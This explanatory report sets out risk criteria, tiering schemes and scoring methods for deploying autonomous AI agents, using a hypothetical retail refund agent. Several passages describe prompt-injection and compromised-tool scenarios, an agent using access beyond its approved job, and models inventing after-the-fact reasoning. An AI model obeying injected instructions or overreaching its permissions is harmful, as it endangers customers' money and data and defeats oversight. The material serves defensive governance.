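# Risk criteria for deploying autonomous AI agents

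## What is being decided when an agent is deployed

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans steps and takes actions through tools to reach a goal. A chatbot asked about a missing parcel replies with advice, while an agent with the right tools can find the order, refund the customer and email them to confirm it. Companies already use agents to write code, answer support requests, run payroll and fill in compliance questionnaires. The organisation that uses an agent is its deployer, whoever built the software. Someone at the deployer has to decide whether to give the agent access to live systems, and risk criteria are the questions that person has to answer first.

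There is no settled definition of an agent, as Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework describes agents as systems that plan and act over several steps with some independence. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its Claude models, defines an agent more broadly as an AI system with tools that let it act. Deployers should probably use the broader definition, because a system that calls a payment tool once, without any plan, can still pay the wrong person.

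Some jobs do not need an agent. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook produced with the consultancy Capgemini, recommends ordinary automation when someone can write out every step in advance, because it is more predictable and easier to maintain. An agent makes sense when the goal and the limits are clear but the steps are not.

### The parts of an agent

An agent is built around a model, usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. The developer adds standing instructions, which set the agent's role and limits; memory, which carries over information from earlier steps or conversations; and tools, which connect the agent to other software such as a database, an email account or a payment system. Permissions determine what the agent can do with each tool. For example, the same database tool might let the agent only read customer records,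 or also change them.

These parts work in a loop. The model receives its instructions, the request and anything relevant from memory, and outputs a next step, such as a query to the order database. The surrounding software runs the query and passes the result back to the model as more text. The loop repeats until the job ends or something halts it.

Prompt injection exploits this loop. The model receives outside material, such as a customer's email, as text alongside the deployer's instructions, so an attacker can hide instructions in that material to redirect the agent. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a guide by six cyber agencies from five countries, gives the example of a phishing email that gets an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

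A deployer that rents its model from a vendor has little control over the model, but it usually chooses the agent's tools and permissions, and those choices often matter more. The World Economic Forum points out that the same agent poses very different risks depending on whether it can change records, export data or trigger payments. A vendor's safety tests on the model therefore cover only part of the risk.

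### Why acting changes the risk

A person can ignore a wrong answer, but when an agent makes a wrong payment, the money has already left the account by the time anyone notices, and recovering it may depend on the recipient's goodwill.

Most of the underlying faults are familiar. Language models make things up, misread requests and carry biases, and IMDA treats agents as inheriting these faults along with the ordinary vulnerabilities of software. When an agent has tools, the faults can affect what it does as well as what it writes. It may book an appointment on the wrong date because it misread a request, or deny a supplier a contract because of a bias. An error in one step can also affect later ones. In one of IMDA's examples, an agent invents a stock figure, and later steps reorder far too much or too little as a result. All this can happen faster than a reviewer can read.

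Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool by an agent, from customers who build on its models. Only 0.8% of the calls, or roughly 8,000, appeared irreversible. Some 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions.

Those figures may be reassuring for a coding agent, but they are uncertain. Claude did the classifying, and Anthropic could not see what customers' systems did with each call, so it may have missed some human review and counted some simulated actions as real. The bigger problem is that nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where people can usually undo an edit to a file. Anthropic's own example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer. An agent that answers customers sends one in almost every task, so the 0.8% average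 is a poor guide to how often it acts irreversibly.

### Action-space and autonomy

An agent's action-space is the set of actions its tools and permissions allow it to take. Its autonomy is how much it decides without a person's involvement, which depends on its instructions and on where people step in. The two are easy to confuse because a powerful agent and an unsupervised one both sound dangerous.

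IMDA distinguishes autonomy from action-space using different versions of a software-engineering agent. One version can search and read any file to diagnose a fault without asking permission, but it cannot change files or reach outside systems, so it has a good deal of autonomy and a small action-space. Another can browse the web and modify files, but a person must approve each step, so it has a large action-space and little autonomy. If left alone, the first version may waste an afternoon on a wrong diagnosis. The second is safe only while the approver actually reads the requests.

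The World Economic Forum (2025) uses "authority" to mean much the same thing as action-space, and describes both properties as design choices rather than facts about the technology. A deployer can reduce one without changing the other. Removing a tool limits the damage an error can do, while adding an approval step makes the error less likely to get through.

The number of tools an agent has is a poor measure of its action space. Some agents have a single tool that controls a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, and can do almost anything a person at that computer could.

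### Criteria, controls and the risk that remains

A criterion is a question someone must answer about the agent before deployment. The assessment that follows uses six criteria, covering identity, ownership, boundaries, safety, explainability and shutdown control. A control requirement is the specific safeguard needed to meet a criterion. Evidence is the record or test result that shows the safeguard exists and works.

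One question is whether staff can stop the agent. The control requirement might be a way to pause it and revoke its access. The World Economic Forum accepts a control design as evidence only at the design stage. Before release, it asks for results from a test of pausing the agent and revoking its access in the environment where it will run. It also wants proof that the controls are in place and that the agent cannot bypass them in normal operation.

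People can easily accept a diagram of an agent's restrictions in place of a test, because the diagram exists early, it looks thorough, and the people who drew it believe it. In a case study on the open-source agent platform OpenClaw, IMDA suggests testing the restrictions by attempting the actions that the agent is supposed to be unable to take.

Controls matter because they can reduce the risk an agent poses. Inherent risk is the risk before any controls apply, and residual risk is what remains once they are in place. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, and a control can lower either the likelihood or the severity.

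Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company whose system IMDA describes, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Without controls, a confused or hijacked agent could in principle transfer all the money in the company's bank account. The company therefore declares a ceiling on the total transfer before each run, and secure hardware outside the agent blocks anything above it. Salaries and bank details also stay inside that hardware, so the agent never sees them. These controls reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. A ceiling on the total would not, by itself, catch a payroll that overpaid one employee and underpaid another.

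Official guidance differs on how much of this residual risk an organisation should tolerate. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which on a plain reading rules out payroll. IMDA includes Terminal 3 among its examples of the framework in practice, and leaves each organisation to decide whether its residual risk is tolerable. The agencies write with critical infrastructure and defence in mind, which explains some of their caution. Their advice is still a fair warning to anyone about to let an agent handle money. The case for doing so has to rest on the controls, and a named person has to accept responsibility for the risk that remains.

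### Who decides, and when

In the World Economic Forum's scheme, approving a deployment takes at least two people. The deployment owner answers for what the agent does in the workflow, and the risk owner accepts the risk on the organisation's behalf. Security or compliance staff also approve the deployment where the level of risk requires it. In IMDA's account, senior leaders have already defined which uses the organisation permits. The vendor can supply information, but the deployer remains accountable.

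These people are approving a specific use of the agent. What it can do is usually well understood by then, but the Forum finds that organisations struggle more to decide what it should have authority to do. Each authorisation in the Forum's playbook covers one deployment in one workflow, so the same software needs a separate decision if another department wants it for another job. Approval can also come with limits. When GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, introduced coding agents, it began with its own employees, on lower-risk systems, and without access to external tool servers. It widened their use after building more controls.

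An organisation should decide whether to deploy an agent at its first release, and again whenever the agent gets a new tool, a new model or wider access. Otherwise, the organisation ends up running an agent that nobody approved. A new tool lets the agent take more kinds of action. A new model may behave differently under the same instructions and permissions, and the old model's test results no longer apply. With wider access, the same mistake can affect more data or money.

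In a hypothetical scenario from the Australian Cyber Security Centre's guide, a company skips this step. It adds a third-party scheduling component to an agent that sorts support tickets, without thoroughly checking the component's privileges. An attacker compromises the component. Because the agent still relies on permissions that the system checked only once, at start-up, the attacker can use it to reach sensitive account functions, and then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. None of this requires an unusual attack on the model.

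IMDA suggests a lighter review process for minor changes to an agent, such as prompt refinements, and a full one for model updates or adjustments to autonomy. But an agent's instructions are one of the main things that determine its autonomy, so a small prompt edit can belong in the second category. For example, deleting the line "ask a colleague before closing an account" removes a person from the decision. Deployers therefore have to choose the level of review based on what an edit changes, even when the edit is small.

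Events outside the agent can also reopen the decision. IMDA's triggers include new regulation, a change in the business and a drop in performance, and the Forum adds incidents.

### The refund agent

A hypothetical retailer wants help with its support inbox. Its agent is also invented, but the type of product is real. *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports on new customer-service agents from Amazon's cloud business.

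The retailer receives 400 support emails a day. An agent built on a vendor's model reads them, looks up orders, issues refunds of up to £200 each and writes to customers. At first it uses the support team's shared login, and nobody has tried to stop it.

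## Choosing the criteria and the control each one requires

The six criteria are easy to answer with good intentions alone, so the table below lists, for each one, the control it requires, the evidence an assessor should accept, and an answer that should fail the agent.

Some terms in the table are new. An agent registry is a central list of every agent with its identity, owner and permissions. Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task needs. Time to stop is the time from the start of a fault to the end of the agent's last action. An agent is in a safe state when it has halted and left nothing half-done that causes harm.

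| Criterion | Question | Control requirement | Acceptable evidence | An answer that should fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Can staff tell which agent took an action? | Credentials of the agent's own, and an entry in the agent registry | Logs of real actions that carry the agent's own identity | "It uses the team's login." |
| Ownership | Who answers for the agent, and who accepts the risk that remains? | A named owner and a named person who accepts the residual risk | A dated record that both people confirm | "The support team owns it." |
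| Boundaries | What is the agent able to do, and does the job need all of it? | Least privilege, with limits that hold whatever the model outputs | Attempts at forbidden actions, all of which failed | "Its instructions tell it not to." |
| Safety | Does the agent behave acceptably within its boundaries, even when someone tries to mislead it? | A pass mark, fixed in advance, on realistic tests that include prompt injection | Results for the exact version that will go live | "The vendor tested the model." |
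| Explainability | Can staff work out what the agent did, and why? | A log of what the agent read and did, which the agent cannot alter | An outsider's reconstruction of sample cases from the log | "We can always ask the agent." |
| Shutdown control | Can staff stop the agent in time and leave it in a safe state? | A way to halt it and revoke its access within a maximum time to stop | A timed drill in the environment where the agent will run | "We'd just switch it off." |

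Most of the failing answers sound reasonable, and some describe real precautions. An instruction not to refund more than £200 will usually work, but the model may misread it, and an attacker can override it with prompt injection. Asking the agent to explain itself is also unreliable. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, OpenAI, 2023) warns that a model asked to justify its behaviour afterwards is likely to make up its reasoning.

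The retailer's refund agent would fail on identity today because of its shared login, and on shutdown control because nobody has run a drill.

Some similar questions need separate answers because an agent can pass one and fail the other. For example, an agent can have its own credentials but no owner because the person who set it up has left. Baylor University's *Governing Agentic AI* (2026), a briefing for business leaders, combines the two in a single question about whether the agent has a unique identity and a named person accountable for it. A busy team could answer yes after checking only the credentials. Boundaries and safety also need separate answers, because a £200 limit does not stop the agent from paying £200 to the wrong customer.

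A longer list would catch more risks, but few teams would finish it. Lee, Perera and colleagues (2024) assembled 245 questions at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, for *Responsible AI Question Bank*. When they tried an early version on eight AI projects, they chose three to five questions for each of eight ethical principles, or 24 to 40 in all, and allowed an hour and a half for each interview.

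### Why each control has to be testable

Each criterion needs a test that an agent can fail. Otherwise, an agent with no working safeguards can pass as easily as one with several. "The agent must protect customers' privacy" is a sensible aim, but it is too broad to test this way. "The agent cannot read card numbers" is narrower and more useful, because an assessor can log in with the agent's credentials, try to open a card record, and fail the agent if the record opens.

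ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and risk managers, gives the example of a company that authorises an agent to draft replies to support tickets. To write better replies, the agent pulls customers' purchase histories, cross-checks billing and searches the complaint logs. Its credentials permit all of this, although nobody approved it. The words "drafts replies" on an approval form describe the job but do not restrict the agent to it. ISACA recommends logging what the agent does and raising an alert when it goes beyond its approved job, even if its credentials are valid. An assessor can test that alert by prompting the agent to look up a billing record.

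Yes-or-no questions make the problem worse. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their own question bank consists mostly of such questions, and warn that this can encourage box-ticking unless each answer comes with evidence. They also found that existing frameworks depend heavily on the assessor's own judgement. Choosing what to test still takes judgement, but a second person can repeat a test and get the same result.

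Teams need to set the pass mark before they run the test. Baylor University suggests that executives ask whether staff can list every agent now, trace everything each agent did in the past 24 hours, and revoke any agent's access within minutes. These are good tests, partly because staff can run them on an ordinary workday. But "within minutes" could mean two minutes or fifty, and a team that chooses the number after the test will be tempted to choose one it has already met.

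Evidence also goes out of date. In its guide for bank examiners, the US regulator of national banks (OCC, 2026) describes assurance as evidence that controls *continue* to operate effectively. Each test result therefore needs a date and a record of the version tested.

Testing suits some criteria better than others. For ownership, an assessor can check that the named owner exists, knows about the role and answers the phone at the weekend, but no test can establish whether that person would shut down a profitable agent on thin evidence. Deployers should still run the checks they can.

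### What other lists include

No single standard sets the six criteria. Other organisations have published lists that overlap with this one but divide the subject differently.

OpenAI's paper is the oldest of the five compared here. Shavit and colleagues proposed seven practices:

- checking that an agent suits its task
- limiting its actions and requiring approval for some of them
- giving it cautious default behaviour
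- making its activity legible to the user
- monitoring it automatically
- making its actions traceable to a person
- keeping the ability to interrupt it

They offered these practices as a starting point and left open how a deployer could test whether an agent keeps to its limits. They also noted that none of the practices covered protecting agents from hijackers. That gap makes the list look dated now that hijacking is a central concern of the official guidance.

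The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies group risks by what can go wrong, using five categories: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. Structural risks are faults that arise or spread through the connections between agents and tools. Accountability risks arise when nobody can trace what caused an action.

One incident can fall into several of these categories. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action carries the identity of a trusted agent. Narrower access would have limited the damage, and better identity checks might have exposed the attack sooner.

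Australia's Digital Transformation Agency organises its list around the life of a system, from design to decommissioning. Its addendum to the government's technical standard for AI contains eight statements, AGT.1 to AGT.8, with 25 numbered criteria. The statement on decision points and approvals has seven criteria, more than any other. The addendum also refers to an existing rule, Criterion 147, for shutdown and decommissioning.

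Baylor University uses five dimensions: identity, behaviour, data boundaries, access scope and failure response. It adds seven questions to ask before deployment, three of them about access. ISACA has four questions. They cover the chain of delegation from a person to the agent and onwards, the tools the agent can call, the access it actually uses, and the minimum record an agent needs before approval.

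The table below compares the five lists with the six criteria.

| Criterion | Shavit and colleagues | Australian Cyber Security Centre | Digital Transformation Agency | Baylor University | ISACA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Yes | Yes, under privilege | No separate statement | Yes | Yes |
| Ownership | As an overall goal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Boundaries | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
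| Safety | Yes | Yes | Yes | Monitoring in use | Monitoring in use |
| Explainability | Actions and reasons | Actions and reasons | Actions and reasons | Mainly actions | Mainly actions |
| Shutdown control | Yes | Among the practices, not the risk categories | Yes | Yes | Planned retirement only |

Boundaries appear in every list as a main heading or question. Every list also calls for a record of the agent's actions and an accountable person or organisation. Shavit and colleagues, however, treat accountability as the purpose of their seven practices rather than as one of them.

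The lists differ more on safety. Three call for testing the agent's behaviour before release, while those from Baylor University and ISACA concentrate on spotting deviations once the agent is running. That may be enough for an agent that drafts text for a person to check, but with the refund agent, the first sign of bad behaviour could be a bad payment.

ISACA's list also omits how quickly staff could stop the agent during a fault. On shutdown, it covers only how the deployer will eventually retire the agent and remove its access. An agent with a good retirement plan could still run all weekend after a fault.

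### NIST's unfinished work on agents

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is probably the most likely source of a common list, because many organisations already use SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. NIST is adapting that catalogue to AI in its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. (An executive order of September 2026 told US agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) An overlay is a selection of controls adjusted for one type of system. NIST plans one for single agents and another for groups of agents, but its project page still listed both as proposed use cases on 20 October 2026.

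One of the most common requests in responses to a NIST consultation on agent security was for an agent-specific profile or overlay, according to the Technology Policy Institute's summary (2026). A profile applies one of NIST's general frameworks to a particular use. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017, last revised September 2026) lists a concept note for a profile of its AI Risk Management Framework, but that profile is for critical infrastructure rather than for agents in general.

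NIST is also deciding how to cover agents in its Cyber AI Profile, which applies its cybersecurity framework to AI. The slides for the *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) list three options: a separate section on agents, additions throughout the profile, or changes only where agents matter most. A sample entry for the second option recommends unique, traceable credentials for agents and tightly limited access. These recommendations closely match the criteria on identity and boundaries.

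Other recent publications cover parts of the six:

- **Identity:** Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, continues a NIST series on how agents identify themselves and obtain permission to act.
- **Safety:** NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and defences against them on 9 November, with comments open until 18 December.
- **Shutdown control:** NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) includes shutting down undesired activity among ten voluntary practices. The three agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but note that the practices may also apply to deployers.

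ISACA is probably right that most organisations will not wait for the finished overlays. Even when finished, the overlays will leave some risks unaddressed, because they focus on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. For example, a secure refund agent could still refuse refunds to customers who are owed them.

### What the six leave out

None of the six criteria covers whether the job needs an agent at all, though other lists raise the issue. Shavit and colleagues begin with whether the agent suits the task, and the OCC begins with a defined purpose. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners suggest considering the full range of alternatives, including dropping a low-value process.

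Whether an agent is needed at all should be a separate question, asked before the six criteria are assessed, because a "no" makes the rest unnecessary. The control is a written purpose and a comparison with the simplest alternative. "Our competitors have one" should not be accepted as a purpose. The written purpose is also useful later, because nobody can judge whether an agent has more access than its job needs until someone has defined the job.

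The retailer can use ordinary code for simple checks, such as whether an order exists and whether the customer has returned the item. The strongest case for using an agent is for emails that code would handle poorly, such as a rambling one about a parcel that arrived late, damaged and addressed to a neighbour.

Privacy mostly fits under boundaries, provided that the boundaries cover what the agent keeps and sends as well as what it can open. The refund agent needs a customer's address to find an order, so a limit on access would not stop it from storing the address in memory and revealing it to somebody else. The Digital Transformation Agency has a separate statement on memory, which covers what an agent retains, where the information came from and when the agent deletes it. An assessor can test for such leaks by giving the agent one customer's details and then trying to extract them while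 posing as another customer. The usual legal review should determine whether the retailer may lawfully use the data at all, since that question would arise with any software.

Fairness is harder to classify. The Digital Transformation Agency lists it with safety and performance as something to evaluate, while Lee and colleagues treat it as a separate principle. For the refund agent, it can go under safety but needs its own test. If the agent turns down more claims from customers who write in poor English, a reviewer who checks cases one at a time could miss the pattern, because each refusal might look defensible. The retailer should send the agent the same claims in fluent and in broken English and compare how many it approves. Fairness should be a separate criterion if an agent helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a public benefit, because wrongly turning someone down does much greater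 harm and discrimination law may apply.

Third-party components affect several criteria at once. An agent may depend on a vendor's model, a payment tool and a dozen smaller packages, any of which could change without the deployer noticing. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn of attackers who publish malicious tools under names similar to those of real ones. They also note that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions, so a tool's description can be a means of attack.

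The list of approved components is better treated as part of the agent's boundaries than as a seventh criterion, which would mostly repeat the existing ones. ISACA recommends that every approved tool have an owner, a business reason, a fixed version and a review date, and that reviewers check its description for hidden instructions. The safety tests have to run with those exact versions installed. A component that the vendor updates automatically should fail unless the deployer can hold back each update until after repeating the tests.

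Groups of agents are a more serious gap, because each agent might pass all six criteria while the group fails. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a small flaw in coordination causes several agents to keep replanning and handing tasks to one another until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then produce false outputs, which others accept as true. A deployer with connected agents has to ask the six questions about the whole group and about each member. It must also check that staff can stop the whole group, including any agents that other agents have started. The refund agent works alone, so the retailer needs to ask the questions only once.

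## Rating the agent's risk before controls

Assessors should rate an agent's inherent risk before they check any of the six criteria, because the rating determines how strict those checks have to be. An agent that only tells customers where their parcels are may need a short test and a way to stop it within the hour. An agent that pays customers needs harder tests and a way to stop it much faster. Holding every agent to the stricter standard would waste effort on harmless ones, and staff would soon look for ways around it.

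The rating leaves out controls because nobody has tested them yet. If its refund agent were rated low-risk because the agent's instructions forbid large refunds, the retailer would not have to check whether those instructions work.

### Singapore's ten factors

IMDA lists ten factors for an assessor to consider, five that affect how bad a failure would be and five that affect how likely it is. The table below draws on its examples and applies each factor to the refund agent.

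| Factor | Affects | Lower risk | Higher risk | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain and use | Impact | Summarising internal meetings | Carrying out financial transactions | Higher: it pays customers |
| Access to sensitive data | Impact | Public information only | Personal data, especially with lasting memory | Higher: it reads names, addresses and orders |
| Access to external systems | Impact | Internal or sealed-off tools | Sending data to other organisations' systems | Higher: it writes to people outside the company |
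| Scope of actions | Impact | Reading, with a few fixed tools | Changing records, or controlling a whole computer | Mixed: few tools, but one of them moves money |
| Reversibility | Impact | Scheduling a meeting | Emailing people outside the organisation | Higher: it sends emails and payments |
| Autonomy | Likelihood | Following a set procedure | Using its own judgement at every step | Higher: it decides who gets a refund |
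| Task complexity | Likelihood | Listing action points from a meeting | Applying a nuanced policy | Mixed: most emails are simple, some are not |
| Exposure to external systems | Likelihood | Reading material that trusted staff maintain | Reading the open web | Higher: anyone can email it |
| Outside supplier | Likelihood | Built in-house, with full visibility | Run by a vendor that reveals little | Mixed: the model is a vendor's |
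| System complexity | Likelihood | One agent working in sequence | Several agents that hand work to one another | Lower: it works alone |

External systems appear in both halves of the list. They can make a failure worse because the agent can leak data to them or overload them with requests, and more likely because they can feed the agent hidden instructions.

IMDA attaches no weights to the factors and does not claim that the list is complete, so counting the entries marked "higher" would be a mistake. An agent that can irreversibly delete a customer database is dangerous even if it is rated lower-risk on the other nine factors.

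Some risk factors matter mainly in combination. An agent that reads strangers' emails poses a small risk if it can only sort them into folders, but a large one if it can also pay people. IMDA recommends finding such combinations through taint tracing, which maps every route that untrusted data can take through a system. In the refund agent, one route runs from a customer's email through the model to the payment tool, so what a stranger writes can influence a payment.

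Impact is usually easier to rate than likelihood because an assessor can work out most of it from the agent's tools and permissions, which are on record. Likelihood is closer to guesswork before the agent has run, especially when it depends on whether someone will attack. If the likelihood is unclear, it is safer to base the rating on impact.

### Sorting tasks into tiers

Even with a list of factors, someone must still decide what an agent may do. In a case included in IMDA's framework, Dayos, a Singapore-based business-automation company, used three questions to decide. The company replaced its own IT-ticketing software with an agent that reads every internal request, judges its urgency and complexity, and either resolves it or passes it to a person. The changeover took 45 days and cut licence costs by $121,000 a year.

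Before launch, Dayos scored every type of ticket on these questions:

- **Severity:** How bad is it if the agent gets this wrong?
- **Reversibility:** Can someone undo the action?
- **Feasibility of oversight:** Is it realistic for a person to review each step?

The scores put each type of ticket in one of three risk tiers.

| Tier | Share of tickets | Rating | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
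| 1 | 60% | Low severity, fully reversible | Password resets, access requests, status enquiries | Propose a solution, adjust it until the user confirms, and close the ticket without an engineer |
| 2 | 30% | Moderate severity, partly reversible | Changes to the list of ledger accounts, faulty links between systems | Investigate, write up the probable cause and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve before it runs |
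| 3 | 10% | High severity, limited reversibility | Releases of live software, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

In tier 1, the agent records its classification of each ticket and its confidence, and a reviewer audits a sample of these records biweekly. Dayos may later let the agent handle some tier 3 tasks, after proving safeguards such as real-time anomaly detection in live use.

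The scheme's main strength is that it rates types of task rather than the agent as a whole. The agent can close a status enquiry by itself but has no part in a security change. With a single rating, Dayos would have had to either review thousands of trivial tickets or trust the agent with its live systems.

Some of the placements are doubtful, though. Dayos treats password resets as fully reversible, but an attacker who persuades the agent to reset a colleague's password can read that colleague's files. An engineer can reset the password again but cannot undo the disclosure. The confirmation step would not help, because the attacker would be the one confirming. Assessors should therefore ask whether someone can undo the consequences of an action, as well as the action itself.

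The boundaries between tiers also need careful wording. Dayos puts access requests in tier 1 and permission changes in tier 3, yet granting access usually means changing permissions. The published case gives no error rates, so it is a good model for building tiers but weak evidence that Dayos set the boundaries correctly.

The pharmaceutical company MSD, another of IMDA's cases, uses its rating to decide how much review an agent gets. It sorts agents into five levels of agency, based on factors such as their permissions, the data they can reach and how much human oversight they have. Agents at the lower levels get a quick review, and those in the middle go through the company's existing AI impact assessment. Agents at the higher levels need a review by the team responsible for the company's overall IT design, with testing where appropriate.

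MSD does not consider monitoring sufficient at the highest levels. It is building software that enforces policy while agents run, and will not enable the higher levels of autonomy until that software is in place. By default, it also confines an agent that comes with a vendor's software to that vendor's own system. The vendor has probably tested the agent there, but may not have tested how it acts on other platforms.

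With 75,000 employees, MSD could not give every agent a full review. A smaller company can also rate its agents by risk, using two or three levels.

### Levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, gives a more detailed scale for one of the ten factors. It defines five levels by the role left to the user. The table applies them to a refund, with an employee as the user.

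| Level | The employee's role | How a refund happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The employee handles the case and asks the agent to look things up |
| 2 | Collaborator | The employee and the agent divide the work, and the employee can take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the employee for advice along the way |
| 4 | Approver | The agent does the work and asks only for approval of important actions, or for help when stuck |
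| 5 | Observer | The agent pays the customer alone, and the employee can only read the log or switch the agent off |

Like the World Economic Forum, the essay treats autonomy as a design choice, so a deployer that rents a very capable model can still choose a low level of autonomy for a risky job.

The level does not measure which actions the agent can take, so a high level does not always mean high risk, and a lower level does not guarantee safety. The essay points out that levels 4 and 5 carry similar risks if the level 4 agent needs only a simple approval to do the same thing. For example, if an employee approves every refund without reading it, a level 4 agent is in practice a level 5 agent.

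The essay also proposes autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate. A developer would give an outside body, which could be a government agency, a non-profit or a company, a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a set of arguments and evidence that the agent stays at or below a given level. The outside body would run its own private tests and issue the certificate if the agent passed. The certificate would cover one combination of model, instructions, tools and setting, so the developer would have to renew it after adding a new tool.

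Such a certificate could save a deployer some work by providing independent evidence of when the agent asks for help. The deployer would still have to decide whether that level suits the job.

The suggested test has a more serious problem. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If the agent reaches the pass mark, it counts as level 5. If not, the evaluator adds approvals, then advice, and so on until it passes, and the amount of help determines the level. A clumsy agent could get a low level because it needed so much help, even if its deployer plans to run it with none. That agent would be among the most dangerous to leave alone. A deployer should instead use the level at which the agent will run.

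### Turning the rating into a number

Some systems calculate a score instead of using tiers or levels. A number looks more objective and makes a long list of agents easier to sort. Three recent systems show how the calculation works and how much it depends on judgement.

**AURA.** Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, score each action that an agent might take. The assessor chooses several dimensions of risk, such as privacy or reversibility, and the contexts in which the action might happen. Each combination of dimension and context gets a score from 0 to 1. The calculation has two steps:

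- dimension score = sum of (context weight × score), where the context weights add up to 1
- overall score = 100 × sum of (dimension weight × dimension score) ÷ sum of the dimension weights

Under the sample thresholds, an action that scores below 30 is approved automatically, one that scores from 30 to 60 gets safeguards, and anything higher goes to a person. In the paper's example, an agent that fills in sign-up forms scores 58, so it has to confirm the user's email address and identity before it continues. The paper doesn't include the weights behind that score, so the calculation below uses invented numbers for a refund of up to £200. It assumes 80% of requests come from known customers and 20% from unfamiliar senders.

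| Dimension | Weight | Known customer | Unfamiliar sender | Dimension score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | 5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 |
| Autonomy | 3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| Privacy | 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.28 |

The weighted total is (5 × 0.66) + (3 × 0.70) + (2 × 0.28) = 5.96. Dividing by the total weight of 10 and multiplying by 100 gives 59.6, just inside the middle band. AURA also calculates how unevenly the risk is spread, because a moderate average can hide one very high score.

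**The AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS).** This system comes from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that works on software security. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced the current version in March. It rates one vulnerability at a time, starting from its score on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard scale from 0 to 10 for flaws in ordinary software. It then adds an uplift for the ways in which an agent could make the flaw worse:

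- uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (factor total ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
- final score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor total adds up scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 for ten properties of the agent, including its autonomy, tools, memory and ability to modify itself. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown that an attack works, and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. An assessor rating inherent risk should leave this factor at 1.

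In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker uses prompt injection to gradually change an online assistant's goal until it gives inaccurate answers. The flaw scores only 2.1 on the ordinary scale, but the assistant's factor total is 6.5. The uplift is (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98, which brings the final score to 7.1, or "High". With strong safeguards, the score would fall to 4.7, or "Medium".

Breaking the score down suggests what to fix. When most of the score comes from the uplift, OWASP advises restricting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory, because patching the original flaw would achieve little.

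**The Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework.** GovTech Singapore's framework does not give the agent an overall score. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, start with what the agent can do, such as search the internet, run code or make business transactions. A central register lists the risks that come with each capability, along with those that come with the agent's parts and design. The assessor rates every listed risk from 1 to 5 for impact and again for likelihood. The rule is then simple:

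- a risk needs controls if impact ≥ the impact threshold and likelihood ≥ the likelihood threshold

The organisation sets the thresholds for both impact and likelihood. In the paper's first example, a research agent might read a malicious website that contains a prompt injection. This risk scores 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood, against thresholds of 3 and 4, so it needs controls. The recommended controls include filtering web content before it reaches the model. Of the 38 risks that apply to the research agent, 10 pass both thresholds, resulting in 17 controls.

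A second example, an agent that builds web apps, has 48 applicable risks, of which 25 need controls. The increase comes partly from its wider capabilities and partly from its more cautious owner, which sets the likelihood threshold at 3 instead of 4. The counts therefore cannot show how much riskier one agent is than the other.

For a deployer, ARC is probably the most practical of the three because it leads directly to a list of controls. Its results are also easier to challenge, since a colleague can dispute the rating of one risk without working through a formula.

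### Would two assessors reach the same result?

Two careful people could easily reach different results with any of these systems, as small changes to the worked examples show.

In the AURA calculation, moving one point of weight from privacy to reversibility raises the score from 59.6 to 63.4, so the refund now needs a person's attention even though the agent has not changed.

The AIVSS example is just as sensitive. OWASP gives the online assistant a full point for self-modification because an attacker can get it to update its own goal. But the scoring guide reserves a full point for agents that can change their tools or control flow, or run code. An assessor who followed the guide literally might award half a point, which would lower the final score to 6.7 and the rating from "High" to "Medium".

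In the ARC example, the app-building agent might delete a database. Khoo and colleagues rate the likelihood at 4 out of 5, though they describe such failures as relatively rare and hard to reproduce. Another assessor might reasonably choose 2, which would put the risk below the threshold, and the framework would no longer require any control against it.

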